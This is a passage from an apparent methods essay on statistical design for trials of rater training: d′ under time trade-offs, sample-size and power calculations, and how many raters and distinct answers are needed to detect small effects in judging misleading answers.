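Measuring time per answer is essential because trained raters may do better only by working longer. Suppose untrained raters spend three minutes per answer, catch 50% of misleading answers and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. After a course, they spend six minutes, catch 60% and still wrongly reject 10%, so their d′ rises from 1.28 to about 1.54. The company could have two untrained raters spend three minutes each and reject any answer that either of them rejects. If their errors were independent, they would catch 75%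 and wrongly reject 19%, for a d′ of about 1.55. The course would then have improved d′ no more than adding a second untrained rater, which takes the same total time.

Real raters share some mistakes, so a second opinion would probably help less than that. The researchers could separate the effects of skill and time directly by giving half of each group a fixed time limit and letting the others take as long as they liked.

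### How many raters

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The table applies the formula to the average effects from lie-detection research and shows how a trial with 150 people per group would do.

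| Comparison | Difference (d) | People needed per group | Power with 150 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training and no training | 0.33 | 144 | 82% |
| Real training and placebo | 0.18 | 485 | 34% |
| Placebo and no training | 0.15 | 700 | 25% |

A trial with 150 people per group would probably detect an average course's advantage over no training, but would usually miss its advantage over a placebo. Guo and colleagues had about 150 people in each group, so their result of 0.15 doesn't show that the briefing failed. Even separate pools of raters may be too small. The pools in *Human-AI Complementarity* had about 80 active raters each, enough to detect only differences of about 0.44 or more.

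Longer tests can reduce the number of raters needed. On a 20-answer test, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points. If scores varied only by chance, giving each rater 100 answers would cut the number needed per group from about 490 to about 100. But raters of technical answers probably differ a lot in real ability. If their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would still need about 490 raters per group, even with 100 answers each. Adding a test of the same length before the lesson would cut that to about 180, because the two scores would correlate at about 0.8 and researchers could adjust for each rater's starting ability.

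### How many answers

Even thousands of raters can't make up for too few different answers. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) showed this in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* by drawing thousands of simulated experiments from 19,348 real lie-or-truth verdicts. When every verdict in an experiment was about the same speaker, increasing the judges from 100 to 1,000 reduced the standard deviation of the results only from 7.7 to 6.0 points. When 20 judges each assessed 50 speakers, also giving 1,000 verdicts, it was 1.8 points.

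The recommended minimum is 500 verdicts, and 20 speakers if there are 50 judges. But those numbers are for estimating average accuracy to within about 10 points, and a training trial has to detect a much smaller difference.

For raters, the number of different answers in the test probably matters more than the number of models. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* found that differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in verdicts, while speakers did not differ in how detectable they were. A lesson may also help with some answers and hurt with others. Suppose its effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 answers, the estimate of the average effect would typically be off by about 4.5 points, which is more than the usual benefit of training, no matter how many people took the test. With 400 answers, it would be off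 by about 1 point.

Researchers could prepare 200 misleading and 200 sound answers and give each rater a random selection, as Guo and colleagues did with their claims. Each rater could first take a realistic test with 5 misleading answers and 95 sound ones, then a test with 50 of each. With no repeats, each rater would judge 55 misleading and 145 sound answers, which would take ten hours at three minutes per answer.
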